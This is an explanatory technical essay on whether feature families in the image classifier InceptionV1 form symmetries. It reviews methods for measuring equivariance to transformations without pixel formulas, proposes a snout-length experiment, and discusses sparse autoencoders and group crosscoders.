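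The training data may be insufficient too. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that learning such a representation takes more than still observations. Dean and colleagues summarise the result as requiring a training set that contains transitions from one state of the world to another. InceptionV1 trained on separate labelled photographs, with no transitions showing the same dog's snout changing length. The argument does not cover the extra information that labels provide, so InceptionV1 could still have learned a regular response, but there is no general reason to expect one.

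Hinton and colleagues, by contrast, supplied the transformation during training. In a preliminary experiment, they gave a network stereo pictures of cars and the exact rotation between the input view and the desired view. The network then produced new views, including some of car models that were not in its training data. They say this method can make a capsule represent any property that an experimenter can manipulate in a known way. Snout length would be such a property in computer-generated dogs.

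A more modest option is to keep the group acting on images but require equivariance to only part of it. In *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data*, Romero and Lohit (2021) call a network partially equivariant if the usual condition holds for every image and every transformation in some subset of the group, but not necessarily for the other transformations. The subset might contain the rotations between −90 and 90 degrees, which suits faces and elephants because photographs seldom show them upside down. Two rotations of 60 degrees make 120, which is outside the subset, so partial equivariance is generally only approximate. It is exact if the subset is a group.

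Romero and Lohit built networks that learn how much rotation each layer should allow. In one test, they rotated handwritten sixes by any angle and labelled them sixes if the rotation was up to 90 degrees either way, and nines otherwise. A fully equivariant network scored 50%, no better than guessing, because its design prevented it from telling the rotations apart. The partially equivariant network scored 100%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, partial equivariance raised accuracy from 51.55% to 57.31% in a version that sampled 16 rotations. On digits rotated at random, where full equivariance suits the task, the two networks were nearly equal, at 99.24% and 99.18%.

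Partial equivariance handles end points well, along with gaps like those among the curve detectors. It doesn't supply the missing rule for how a change in snout length changes the pixels, because Romero and Lohit start from a known group that acts on every image. To cover snout length, one would have to combine partial equivariance with hidden factors and treat a group as acting on a dog's measurements over a limited range.

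Weight symmetry can be checked from a network's weights, without any images. In the rule that Olah and colleagues give, *T* could exchange each dog feature with a human feature. If the connections matched under this exchange, exchanging the activations in one layer would exchange them in the next. The match would not show whether replacing a dog with a human in an image exchanges the activations.

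Exact weight symmetry for a category swap also can't extend down to the pixels. Suppose the dog and human detectors receive their input from edges and textures that the swap leaves unchanged. Weight symmetry would then give both detectors the same weights, making them the same detector. If the swap also rearranges the edges and textures, the same argument applies to the layer below, and so on down to the pixels. No rearrangement of pixels turns dogs into humans, so the symmetry must break at some layer. Rotation symmetry can hold at every layer because rotating an image does rearrange its pixels.

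The loosest option is to call these families symmetric by analogy, meaning that their members play corresponding roles. An analogy can still lead to discoveries. Higgins and colleagues recall that Mendeleev predicted gallium and germanium from gaps in his periodic table. Similarly, someone who finds detectors for short snouts facing left and right, and for long snouts facing left, might look for a detector for long snouts facing right. But the analogy doesn't predict how much that detector should respond, so almost any result is compatible with it.

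It seems best to treat viewpoint and snout length as hidden factors that vary over a limited range, because an experimenter can set each as a number in a three-dimensional model and measure the network's response. This approach is less useful for a category swap, because the model has no comparable setting that turns a particular dog into its human counterpart.

### When exchanging human and animal equals a flip

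In one case in InceptionV1, a change of category has the same effect as a classical symmetry. One unit in the human-beside-animal pair detects a human on the left and an animal on the right, and its partner detects the reverse. To simplify the published weights, suppose each unit gives weight 1 to detectors that match its preferred arrangement and −1 to those that match the reverse. The first unit then adds the activations for a human on the left and a dog on the right, and subtracts those for a dog on the left and a human on the right. Its partner does the opposite.

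Take a picture with a human on the left, who activates the human detector at 0.8, and a dog on the right, which activates the dog detector at 0.6. Assume that both detectors respond equally well to mirrored figures, and equally well to the new figures after an exchange. With negative totals set to zero, the two units respond as follows:

| Picture | "Human left, animal right" | "Animal left, human right" |
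|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 | 0 |
| Mirrored | 0 | 1.4 |
| Human and dog exchanged | 0 | 1.4 |
| Mirrored and exchanged | 1.4 | 0 |

Mirroring the image and swapping the human and the dog have the same effect on this pair, and doing both restores the original response. The colour contrast units behave similarly when the hue or the orientation changes by 180 degrees. A computer can apply both of those changes to any picture, but in the human and dog case there is a pixel rule only for the mirroring.

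The effect of the exchange is inferred from the published weights, and no published experiment appears to have measured it. Their signs support the inference, but the weights from the human and dog detectors may differ in size. If they do, the response to the exchange would differ from the response to the mirror image.

If the inference holds, a change with no pixel rule can still have a simple and regular effect on some of a network's features. That would not establish that InceptionV1 has a general rule for turning dogs into humans, because in a picture that already contains both, one can exchange them by moving each to the other side, without deciding which human corresponds to which dog. The pair of features also can't distinguish this exchange from a reflection, so its responses alone can't show that the network represents the change of category. Other features might distinguish them,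 because a reflection reverses the direction the human and dog face, while moving them need not.

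## How is equivariance measured when the transformation has no formula?

Researchers can test for equivariance without a pixel formula if they have paired images. For example, they can use a graphics program to draw the same dog with a short snout and with a long one, then record a network's response to each image. The network is equivariant to this change if the same rule maps the first response to the second for every dog. Researchers must choose the change in advance for this test, whereas group crosscoders search a network for feature families that nobody has named.

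Some measures of equivariance require knowing how the pixels move or how the activations should change, while others need only a list of which images belong together.

### Fitting a map between two responses

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, tried to find the rule itself. For a transformation *g*, they looked for a table of weights *M* and a list of constants *b* such that

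*f*(*g*·*x*) ≈ *M* *f*(*x*) + *b*

for every image *x*. As with Higgins and colleagues' definition, some rule always exists if the response determines the image, so they required the rule to be linear and the same for all images.

Their first experiments used a hand-designed image description that records the directions of edges in each small cell of a picture. Even for a block of five by five cells, *M* had about a million weights. They fitted it on 1,000 photographs and tested it on another 1,000. Ordinary least squares, which minimises only the squared error on the fitted images, overfitted badly. Penalising large weights helped, but allowing at most five non-zero weights for each predicted number worked best. For a half turn, the correct map only reorders the numbers. All three methods could represent that map, but only the one with the five-weight limit recovered it exactly.

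They then turned to AlexNet, a convolutional classifier from 2012. They transformed each photograph, applied a fitted map at one layer to undo the effect, and let the remaining layers classify the result. AlexNet misclassified 43% of untransformed photographs. The table gives its error on transformed ones, followed by the share of neuron maps in each layer that were roughly invariant:

| Layer with the map | Error, mirrored | Error, upside-down flip | Error, quarter turn | Invariant to mirroring | Invariant to quarter turn |
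|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 75% | 75% | – | – |
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 44% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 11% |
| 3 | 45% | 46% | 47% | 62% | 31% |
| 4 | 44% | 48% | 49% | 89% | 26% |
| 5 | 44% | 51% | 53% | 100% | 22% |

A linear map in the first layer almost completely undoes a quarter turn. A map in the fifth layer recovers about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the turn. Mirroring does little harm even without a map, because almost every neuron in the fifth layer responds about equally to a photograph and its mirror image.

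A map can restore the correct label without closely reproducing the activations. From the third layer on, the maps that Lenc and Vedaldi trained on the labels restored accuracy best. Maps fitted to the activations reproduced them more closely but led to more classification errors. A map for snout length could likewise help a classifier label an image "dog" without predicting the network's response to the longer snout.

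For AlexNet, the researchers reduced the number of weights in *M* by first moving each activation to the position where the flip or rotation would carry it. This step requires a formula for the movement. For a change of viewpoint, the destination depends on how far each surface is from the camera, and for a category swap, the points have no natural destination. Researchers can still fit *M* to paired images without this step, but *M* then has many more weights.

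*On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) applies such fits to changes of viewpoint in DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. The fits use pairs of views that differ by a fixed turn in depth, such as 30 degrees. One fit allows any linear map, and another allows only orthogonal maps, which rotate or reflect the space of activations without stretching it. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average response scores 0. A negative score for the best orthogonal map is good evidence against an orthogonal rule, but other linear rules might still work.

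*SeeSE3* (2026) reverses the problem by trying to recover the camera's movement from the difference between two responses, using one linear map for all scenes. This failed with the networks' raw features but worked well after the researchers trained a small extra network on top of them. The raw features must therefore contain information about the movement, but the extra network may have created the linear relationship. The same doubt would apply to the method in *Equivariance by Contrast* (2025), which trains a new representation in which an unnamed transformation acts linearly. The method only needs a set of pairs linked by the same transformation, which could be making a snout one step longer. Success would show that a network can learn a rule for snouts, but not that InceptionV1 had learned one.

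### Very small changes

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how fast equivariance breaks down as a transformation begins. Suppose *g* rotates an image by a small angle *t*. The Lie derivative is the limit of

[*g*⁻¹·*f*(*g*·*x*) − *f*(*x*)] / *t*

as *t* approaches zero. In words, one rotates the image slightly, runs the network, rotates the response back, and divides the remaining difference by the angle. For a category score, there is nothing to rotate back. If a one-degree turn lowers the score for "teapot" from 0.90 to 0.88, the rate is roughly −0.02 per degree. The researchers square the result, average it over images and divide by the number of outputs to get the local equivariance error.

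This method can divide the equivariance error among a network's layers. Much of this error came from aliasing, in which fine detail sampled on too coarse a grid appears as a false coarse pattern. Across 410 classifiers, more accurate networks tended to have lower equivariance error. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks had no clear advantage over vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have no comparable built-in symmetry.

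The Lie derivative requires a transformation that can be made arbitrarily small and a rule for undoing its effect on the response. Swapping a dog for a human has no small version unless one invents intermediate forms. Viewpoint and snout length can be changed by small amounts in a three-dimensional model, so one could measure whether the final category scores are invariant to them. In a hidden layer, however, the rule for undoing the effect is missing, because nobody knows how activations should change when a snout grows by a millimetre.

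An incorrect assumption about how the output should change under a transformation can reverse the ranking of networks by equivariance. Schlesinger and colleagues computed the local equivariance error for networks that process sets of points. A network with exact rotation equivariance built in got the worst score, 1.00, and an untrained network got the best, 0.25. The untrained network's output hardly changed when its input changed, so it changed little under rotation.

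### What "invariant" can mean

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, found a similar problem with untrained networks. They measured invariance by rotating each image to eight angles, averaging the eight responses, and calculating how far each response was from that average. They did this for both the features just before the classification step and the final category probabilities. For the features, they divided the result by the typical distance between responses to different images. Otherwise, a network could seem invariant just because all its responses were close together.

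The two versions gave opposite results. On images unlike the training data, the features of untrained networks were much less invariant than those of trained ones, but the untrained networks' final probabilities were the most invariant of all. The researchers suspect this is because an untrained network gives nearly the same probabilities for every image. Anyone who claims that a network is invariant to snout length therefore has to specify which response stays the same and how much it varies between dogs.

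Kvinge and colleagues say that their measures cannot handle changes without a known group, such as a new background. To measure equivariance in a hidden layer, they also need to know how the activations should change. The arithmetic would still work for an invariance test that averages over five rendered snout lengths. But Olah and colleagues reported separate detectors for short and long snouts, which suggests equivariance rather than invariance.

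### Where activity moves and which neurons respond

*SEIS* scores equivariance and invariance separately, without needing a formula for how the response changes. Each neuron in a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations. The method treats the positions in this grid as variables and each image-neuron pair as one observation. It then finds weighted combinations of positions in the original grids that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations in the transformed grids. The equivariance score is the average correlation. The invariance score also measures whether the matched combinations use the same positions.

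The researchers checked the scores on activations they had transformed themselves. When they left the activations unchanged, the invariance and equivariance scores were both near 1. Shifting, scaling or rotating the activations kept equivariance above 0.85 but sharply reduced invariance. Random activations gave scores near zero.

They then trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-100 and tested it on images rotated by up to 15 degrees, shifted by up to 5% and resized by up to 10%. Equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both settled within the first ten passes through the training data. In a vision transformer, equivariance rose from 0.44 to about 0.59 in the middle layers before falling to 0.47, and invariance never rose much above 0.06.

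An equivariant network may still get a low equivariance score on this measure. Schlesinger and colleagues tested it on a network with exact rotation equivariance, in which a rotation moves activity between neurons as well as between positions. The measure registered the movement between positions but treated the movement between neurons as a loss of information. In InceptionV1, activity also moves between the ten curve detectors as a curve turns. If a longer snout moves activity from one detector to another at the same place in the image, *SEIS* could report a loss even though the response changes in a regular way.

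### Comparing responses without knowing the rule

Schlesinger and colleagues propose two measures, MIME and CKALE, that need only paired images. MIME uses mutual information, the amount that one response reveals about another, measured in bits. For original responses *Y* and transformed responses *Y*′, they compute

NMI = 2*I*(*Y*; *Y*′) / [*H*(*Y*) + *H*(*Y*′)]

where *I* is the mutual information and *H* is the total information in each set of responses. The result is 1 if each response determines the other, and 0 if neither reveals anything about the other.

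One test of this measure used all 65,536 possible black-and-white images of four by four pixels. Each filter's output was reduced to a coarse summary of its four quadrants. The Sobel-X filter, which measures change from left to right, scored 1.0 at 180 degrees, where only the sign changes, and 0.195 at 90 degrees. After a quarter turn, it measures what used to be the change from top to bottom, and the original response contains little information about that change. The Laplacian, a filter that treats all four directions alike, scored 1.0 at every quarter turn.

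A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance, because an equivariant network's response changes by a reversible rule, so the responses to the original and changed images must determine each other. A score of 1 doesn't prove equivariance, because the score doesn't restrict what the rule can be. For example, a network that copies its pixels scores 1 even if the change pairs each pug with a randomly chosen borzoi. The score also doesn't show whether applying the rule for one step twice gives the rule for two steps.

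MIME also becomes unreliable when most responses are unique, as they are in a real network. CKALE avoids this by comparing similarities, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA first calculates how similar a layer's responses are for every pair of dogs, with one table for the short-snouted images and another for the long-snouted images. The score is 1 if the tables agree after centring, apart from an overall change of scale. Any orthogonal rule leaves the similarities unchanged, so a score below 1 means the layer is not equivariant under such a rule. Exchanging neurons is an orthogonal rule, so CKALE can register a switch from short-snout to long-snout detectors.

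CKALE correctly ranked the networks that process sets of points. It gave an error of zero for the network with built-in equivariance, 0.009 for a standard network trained on rotated examples, 0.042 for one trained without them and 0.46 for an untrained one. Rotated training examples also helped in most of the researchers' other tasks, including image recognition and simulated fluid flow, but not in colouring grey photographs, perhaps because colouring depends more on texture than on position.

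Neither a low nor a high CKA score is easy to interpret. When the researchers added squared activations to an exactly equivariant response, CKA fell to 0.74 even though the two responses still determined each other. In another test, discarding positions from a feature map raised the true equivariance error by 62%, but CKA stayed at about 0.999. A high score can also come from a change that hardly affects the network. If lengthening a snout by 10% barely alters any activation, the two tables will agree whether or not the network represents snout length.

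The measures compare as follows for changes that have no pixel formula:

| Measure | What it needs besides the images | Viewpoint | Snout length | Category swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted linear map | A linear rule | Yes | Yes | Once each dog has a human partner |
| Lie derivative | Tiny steps and a rule for the response | Final scores only | Final scores only | No |
| Deviation from the average, Kvinge and colleagues | A group and a rule for the response | Invariance only | Invariance only | Invariance only |
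| *SEIS* | A grid of positions | Movement between positions only | Movement between positions only | Movement between positions only |
| MIME | Few distinct responses | Only with a coarse summary | Only with a coarse summary | Only with a coarse summary |
| CKALE | An orthogonal rule | Yes | Yes | Once each dog has a human partner |

### A million weights and 500 pairs

Fitted maps are the most informative option for snout length because they predict the response to a particular dog. They are also the easiest to misuse, because a map fitted to too few pairs can match them all exactly. Suppose a layer has 1,000 features and an experimenter has 500 pairs of short-snouted and long-snouted dogs. A linear map uses 1,000 weights to predict each feature of the response to the long-snouted dog, but the pairs supply only 500 equations for those weights. Unless some of the responses to the short-snouted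 dogs are linear combinations of the others, infinitely many sets of weights satisfy all 500 equations.

The fit would be just as perfect if the experimenter replaced the long-snouted dogs with 500 photographs of teapots. A smaller example shows why. Take a layer with two features and two dogs:

| Dog | Short snout | Long snout |
|---|---|---|
| Pug | (1, 0) | (0.3, 0.8) |
| Beagle | (0, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) |

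A map with the columns (0.3, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1) predicts both long-snout responses exactly because it stores them as its columns. A map could have fitted any other pair of long-snout responses equally well. A third dog provides the first real test, because the map's prediction for it can be wrong. If a bulldog's response is (0.5, 0.5), the map predicts (0.6, 0.45) for the same dog with a longer snout.

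Measures that don't fit a map can also score random pairs as highly as correct ones. When Schlesinger and colleagues applied mutual information to their small images without any filter or summary, correct pairs and randomly shuffled pairs both shared the full 16 bits. Every image was unique, so in any pairing one image determined the other.

Restricting the map helps, as it did with Lenc and Vedaldi's sparse maps, but the experimenter must choose the restriction without looking at the test images. Experimenters can also easily overestimate how much data they have. If the 500 pairs show ten dogs in 50 poses each, they contain only ten examples of how snouts vary between dogs.

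### Checks on a fitted rule

The easiest check is to shuffle the pairs and repeat the whole analysis. If the score hardly changes, it isn't evidence about the transformation. When the transformation is a change in snout length, it is best to shuffle only among dogs in the same pose. Otherwise, the correct pairs could score higher merely because the two dogs in each pair face the same way.

A held-out-object test is harder to pass. The experimenter fits the map on some dogs and tests whether it predicts the responses to others, keeping every image of a test dog out of the fit. A random split of the images isn't enough, because the same beagle can appear on both sides in slightly different poses. Holding out whole breeds is stricter. Researchers have run tests of this kind for changes in viewpoint.

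Another check is to undo the transformation. If one map lengthens snouts and another, fitted separately, shortens them, applying both should restore the original response. The AlexNet method can also be used here. The network is given an image of a long-snouted dog, and the shortening map is applied in a hidden layer to test whether the later layers respond as they would to a short-snouted dog. The label "dog" is too coarse for this test, so the activations of later units or the scores for individual breeds would be more informative.

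Finally, the rules for two changes should combine. Jayaraman and Grauman (2015), in *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion*, studied this for camera movements around 25 toys. If *M*ᵤ is the map for moving the camera up and *M*ᵣ is the map for moving it right, the map for the diagonal movement should be

*M*_d = *M*ᵣ*M*ᵤ

Networks were trained to respond linearly to two camera movements, and equivariance was then measured for both these and diagonal movements. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual responses, divided by how much the camera movement changed the response. An error of 0 means the prediction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better on average than assuming the response doesn't change.

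| Training | Separate movements | Diagonal movements |
|---|---|---|
| Linear response to camera movement only | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Similar response to neighbouring views only | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Toy recognition and linear response | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Toy recognition only | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Training for a linear response clearly carried over to diagonal movements. The network trained only to recognise toys did barely better than assuming no change, but it was small and had only six labelled images of each toy. The experiment is less conclusive about combining movements than the formula suggests, because Jayaraman and Grauman fitted a new map for each diagonal movement instead of multiplying the two separate maps. They also split the photographs at random, so the same toys could appear in the training and test images.

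Passing the combination test isn't enough either, because a family of maps can be consistent with itself and still fail to describe the transformation (*Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, 2026). For example, maps that leave every response unchanged combine perfectly and undo one another, but they don't predict how responses change when the snout does. A network that responds with zero to every image would also pass those checks, which is one reason to divide the error by the size of the actual change.

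### A test for snout length

An experiment on the original claim could start with three-dimensional models of 60 dogs from 12 breeds. Each model would have five snout lengths, each 10% longer than the last, and the experimenter would render each version from 20 directions. This gives 6,000 images and 4,800 pairs that differ by one step in snout length. The camera, lighting, fur, background and position of the dog should stay fixed within each pair. Re-centring the picture after lengthening the snout would add a translation.

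Rendered dogs may differ noticeably from the photographs a network was trained on. Gruver and colleagues found that networks were less equivariant on images unlike their training data, so a poor result could reflect the rendering. The experimenter should first check that InceptionV1 recognises the renderings as dogs, and then repeat the main tests on a smaller set of edited photographs. Editing software produces realistic images but may also change the ears or fur along with the snout, so someone would need to inspect the pairs.

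The first measurement would be to plot the activation of the short-snout and long-snout units against snout length, with a separate plot for each dog. Cammarata and colleagues did the same for curve detectors, plotting their activation against orientation. If the snout units form a family and are not just breed detectors, the activation of one should fall as the other's rises, and this should happen at similar snout lengths in different breeds.

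The next step would be to look for a rule that covers a whole layer. Averaging each neuron's map over the picture reduces the layer's response to perhaps a thousand numbers. The experimenter could fit rules on eight breeds, use two more to choose how strongly to restrict them, and test them on the last two, repeating this until every breed has been in the test set. The simplest rule makes sense to try first. It adds the same list of numbers to every response, so it has only a thousand values to fit. A general linear map has a million and should replace the simple rule only if it predicts new breeds better.

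Each rule should beat three alternatives on those new breeds: assuming no change, using a map fitted to shuffled pairs, and predicting the average response to long-snouted dogs in the same pose. The third comparison matters because a map could predict the response to a typical long-snouted dog without using information about the individual dog. CKALE could provide a quick check for an orthogonal rule, with the shuffled pairs as a baseline.

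The experimenter can then test a one-step rule more strictly by applying it twice to the response for length 1. The result should match the response for length 3, and a separately fitted shortening rule should lead back to the response for length 1. The experimenter could also fit the rule on lengths 1 to 4 and test it on the step from 4 to 5. It may well fail there, since few photographs show snouts longer than a borzoi's. A failure only at that step would suggest that the rule exists but has a limited range.

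Two more sets of images would make the scores easier to interpret. In the first, the ears grow instead of the snout, changing a similar number of pixels. If the snout rule predicts these responses equally well, it isn't specific to snouts. In the second, the flat picture rotates by a small angle, and the experimenter fits and tests a rotation rule using the same breeds as for the snout rule. If the snout rule predicts new breeds about as accurately as the rotation rule does, that would be good evidence for Olah and colleagues' comparison. If the snout rule's error is near 0 for the fitted breeds and near 1 for new ones, it doesn't generalise beyond the breeds used to fit it.

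## Can unnamed invariances and feature families be found from the network itself?

An experimenter who renders dogs with five snout lengths has already chosen which change to study. The network may also respond systematically, or not at all, to changes nobody has thought to test. Researchers have tried to find these regularities by starting from the network instead of a list of transformations. The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a feature.

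### Features spread over several neurons

Olah and colleagues assembled their families from single neurons, which works best if each feature has its own neuron. But a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, an arrangement called superposition.

Suppose a layer has one neuron for curves at 0 degrees and another for curves at 90 degrees. A curve at 0 degrees produces the activations (1, 0), a curve at 90 degrees produces (0, 1), and a curve at 45 degrees produces (0.7, 0.7). Someone who examines the neurons one at a time finds no detector for 45-degree curves, even though the layer has a distinctive response to them. This arrangement works as long as the features seldom occur together. If curves at 0 and 90 degrees meet, the activations are (1, 1), which could also mean an unusually strong curve at 45 degrees.

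A sparse autoencoder searches for such combinations. It rewrites a layer's activations *a* as

*a* ≈ *b* + *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *s* is the strength of that feature in the image. Training reduces the error of this approximation and also penalises the total strength. In the example, describing the 45-degree curve with the two neurons takes a total strength of 1.4, but a third feature in the direction (0.7, 0.7) needs a strength of only 1. The penalty therefore favours adding the third feature.

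Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. Gorton then tested the curve features the same way *Curve Detectors* tested curve neurons, using drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations that no neuron covered.

The autoencoder also split neurons that seemed to combine two features. It separated one double curve detector in mixed3b mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and another double one. Gorton suspected that the remaining double feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties. As the penalty increased, the double feature weakened and the two single ones strengthened. Another neuron, which responded to object boundaries and more strongly to those with fur on one side,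 split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one in the same orientation. A neuron that seems to detect short-snouted dog heads could be a similar mixture, perhaps of a general head feature and a pug feature.

Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't claim to have tested the pattern systematically. The autoencoder for mixed3b also covered only one of the layer's parallel branches, which use filters of different sizes. When Gorton later trained an autoencoder on the whole layer, even the feature most concentrated in that branch had only about 80% of its positive weights there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers, so features may extend beyond a single layer.

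It is also unclear how many curve features there are. As a curve turns, the layer's response changes gradually and returns to where it started, so the responses trace a closed loop, a smooth shape known as a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that users of sparse autoencoders often assume concepts are independent directions, although growing evidence suggests that many lie on manifolds. Goodfire, an interpretability company, explains in *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* that no single feature covers a whole manifold, but a group of features can reconstruct it. In a test on known shapes, Goodfire found that a standard sparse autoencoder divided each shape among many redundant features, while a version that learned features in blocks recovered the shapes more coherently.

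The number of curve features may therefore depend partly on the size of the autoencoder. Snout length could produce an arc with two ends instead of a loop, and an autoencoder might divide it into two features or twenty. Finding a short-snout feature and a long-snout feature would then be only a first step in finding the family.

### Sixteen rotations and their mirror images

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of features without grouping them into families. Gorton automated the grouping with group crosscoders. An ordinary crosscoder describes several sets of activations with one sparse code, for example to compare a network's layers. A group crosscoder uses one sparse code to describe a network's responses to transformed versions of the same image.

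Gorton first rotated an ImageNet photograph to 16 orientations, 22.5 degrees apart, and mirrored each one, giving 32 versions. Gorton then ran every version through InceptionV1, chose a position in the layer mixed3b, favouring positions with high activations, and located the corresponding point in each version. The activations at that point form one block per version, so a layer with 500 neurons would give 32 blocks of 500 numbers, or 16,000 numbers.

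The crosscoder receives only the block for the untransformed photograph. It converts this block into a sparse list of feature strengths and uses them to predict all 32 blocks. Each feature therefore has 32 blocks of its own, which describe what it contributes to the response after each rotation or reflection.

The four imaginary curve detectors show how this reveals a family. With quarter turns only, the features for curves at 0 and 90 degrees would have these blocks:

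| Feature | No turn | 90° turn | 180° turn | 270° turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve at 0° | 0.9, 0.2, 0.0, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.0, 0.2, 0.9 |
| Curve at 90° | 0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.0, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.0, 0.2 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. The two rows have a similarity of 0.40. Shifting the second row's blocks one place to the right, with the last block going to the front, makes the rows identical and raises the similarity to 1.

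Gorton compared every pair of features in this way, trying all 32 rearrangements and keeping the best match:

*S*ᵢⱼ = max over *g* of cos(*d*ᵢ, *g*·*d*ⱼ)

Here *d*ᵢ contains all the blocks of feature *i*, and *g* rearranges the blocks without changing the numbers inside them. A rotation shifts the blocks, and a reflection swaps the rotated half with the mirrored half and reverses part of the order.

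The features of mixed3b formed clusters on a map that places similar features close together, and these clusters largely matched the families researchers had assembled by hand. Features in a cluster of divots and corners ranged from angular to curved. Features from a standard sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer also showed structure within families, but the boundaries between families were less distinct.

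Comparing the blocks within a single feature shows that feature's symmetry. The blocks matched again only after a full turn for curve features, but also after 180 degrees for a line feature, as expected from their geometry. Gorton hadn't built this difference into the method.

The evidence is still mostly visual. It consists of a map of one early layer and similarity charts for three features, and maps of this kind can exaggerate the gaps between clusters. Keeping the best of 32 comparisons also makes unrelated features look more similar, so the scores need to be compared with scores from randomly rearranged blocks. Training finds the best average prediction, so it gives every feature 32 blocks whether or not the network responds to rotation by a regular rule. Measuring the error on rotated versions of new photographs would show how good that prediction is.

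The more basic limit is that Gorton chose the transformation group in advance, so the crosscoder can show which features are rotated versions of one another, but not that a short-snouted head and a long-snouted head belong together.

### Replacing the rotations with snouts

Gorton suggests extending the method to scale and hue, which both have pixel rules. Snout length would require changes to almost every step.

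The first requirement is a large set of edited or rendered dogs. Gorton sampled ten positions from each of the more than a million photographs in ImageNet, and rotating a photograph takes very little computation. The 6,000 renderings in the proposed snout experiment would probably be too few to train a crosscoder with thousands of features. The features could instead come from an autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs, with the renderings used only to measure how each feature changes. Gorton tried something similar with rotations before developing the crosscoder, but recording each existing feature's activation on every transformed image produced very long lists that were awkward to analyse.

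The experimenter also has to decide which points in the original and changed images correspond. A rotation moves every point in the photograph to a known position. But when a snout grows, the eyes stay in place, the nose moves, and the new stretch of snout has no counterpart in the original. A three-dimensional model could supply fixed landmarks, such as the point between the eyes.

Snout lengths also don't form a circle. If blocks stand for steps of lengthening or shortening, a pug at length 1 has blocks for zero to four steps longer, and a borzoi at length 5 has blocks for zero to four steps shorter. Training would have to skip the missing blocks. Comparing two features would mean sliding one row of blocks along the other and scoring only the overlap. A single overlapping block could easily match by chance, so the comparison should require several overlapping blocks.

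A category swap would have only two blocks, one for the original animal and one for its replacement. A dog feature and its human counterpart should have the same two blocks in opposite order. But if the editing software replaces beagles and pugs with the same sort of person, the human blocks will all look alike, and every dog feature will seem to match one general human feature. A convincing result would have to match particular dog features with particular human features, with matches that hold for breeds and people not used in training.

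The search would also have to use a layer much later than mixed3b, one with proper head detectors. As of October 2026, no published group crosscoder appears to cover snout length, viewpoint or category swaps.

### One code for every orientation

A group crosscoder needs more numbers for every transformation in the group. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by separating the content of an image from its orientation. They train an autoencoder to give nearly the same code to an image in every orientation. Separately, they fit a table of weights *M* that predicts how the activations change:

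*f*(*g*ᵖ·*x*) ≈ *M*ᵖ *f*(*x*)

Here *g* is a quarter turn and *p* is the number of turns. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted linear maps too, but here applying the same *M* twice must also predict the response to a half turn, so the combination check is part of the fit.

Erdogan and Lucic tested the method on drawings with one shape in each quarter of the picture, on photographs of galaxies, and on microscope images of blood cells. They scored *M* by the share of the variation in the activations that it predicted, where 1 is perfect. They also scored the assumption that turning the image changes nothing. The last column below combines the two scores to give the share of the actual change that *M* explains:

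| Network and images | Fitted *M* | No change | Share of the change explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| Small fully connected network, shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| Convolutional network, galaxies | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| Vision transformer, blood cells | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

The two small networks were trained on randomly turned shapes, and their responses follow a linear rule almost perfectly. The vision transformer in the third row, trained on ImageNet, scored nearly as high at 0.981, but most of its response hardly changed when the image turned, and *M* missed 38% of the part that did change.

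To test whether the features were useful, the researchers trained small classifiers to answer yes-or-no questions about the shapes. They measured each classifier's F1 score, which is 1 if it finds every positive example without false alarms. In one setting with quarter turns, classifiers given only one number looked for a shape in a particular orientation. They scored about 0.45 with the equivariant autoencoders and 0.11 or less with the standard types. With 16 numbers, they scored 0.80 with the equivariant autoencoders and 0.65 with the best standard type. The equivariant versions scored higher in nearly every comparison on the shapes, although a large standard autoencoder was better for finding a shape's position in one setting with flips.

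The orientation scores may overstate the advantage. Turning the reconstructed activations back to the right orientation requires knowing how far the image was turned, which is part of what the classifier is supposed to predict. The galaxies and blood cells provide a cleaner test, because their labels don't depend on orientation and the classifiers used only the codes. The equivariant versions gave the best results there too.

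They did so even though they often reconstructed the activations less accurately. In a test on artificial activations with known features, the equivariant autoencoders recovered those features better than standard autoencoders did when there were many features, again with larger reconstruction errors. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that the standard autoencoders reduce their error by using features that don't correspond to anything real. If so, a low reconstruction error would be weak evidence that a search had found a real snout family.

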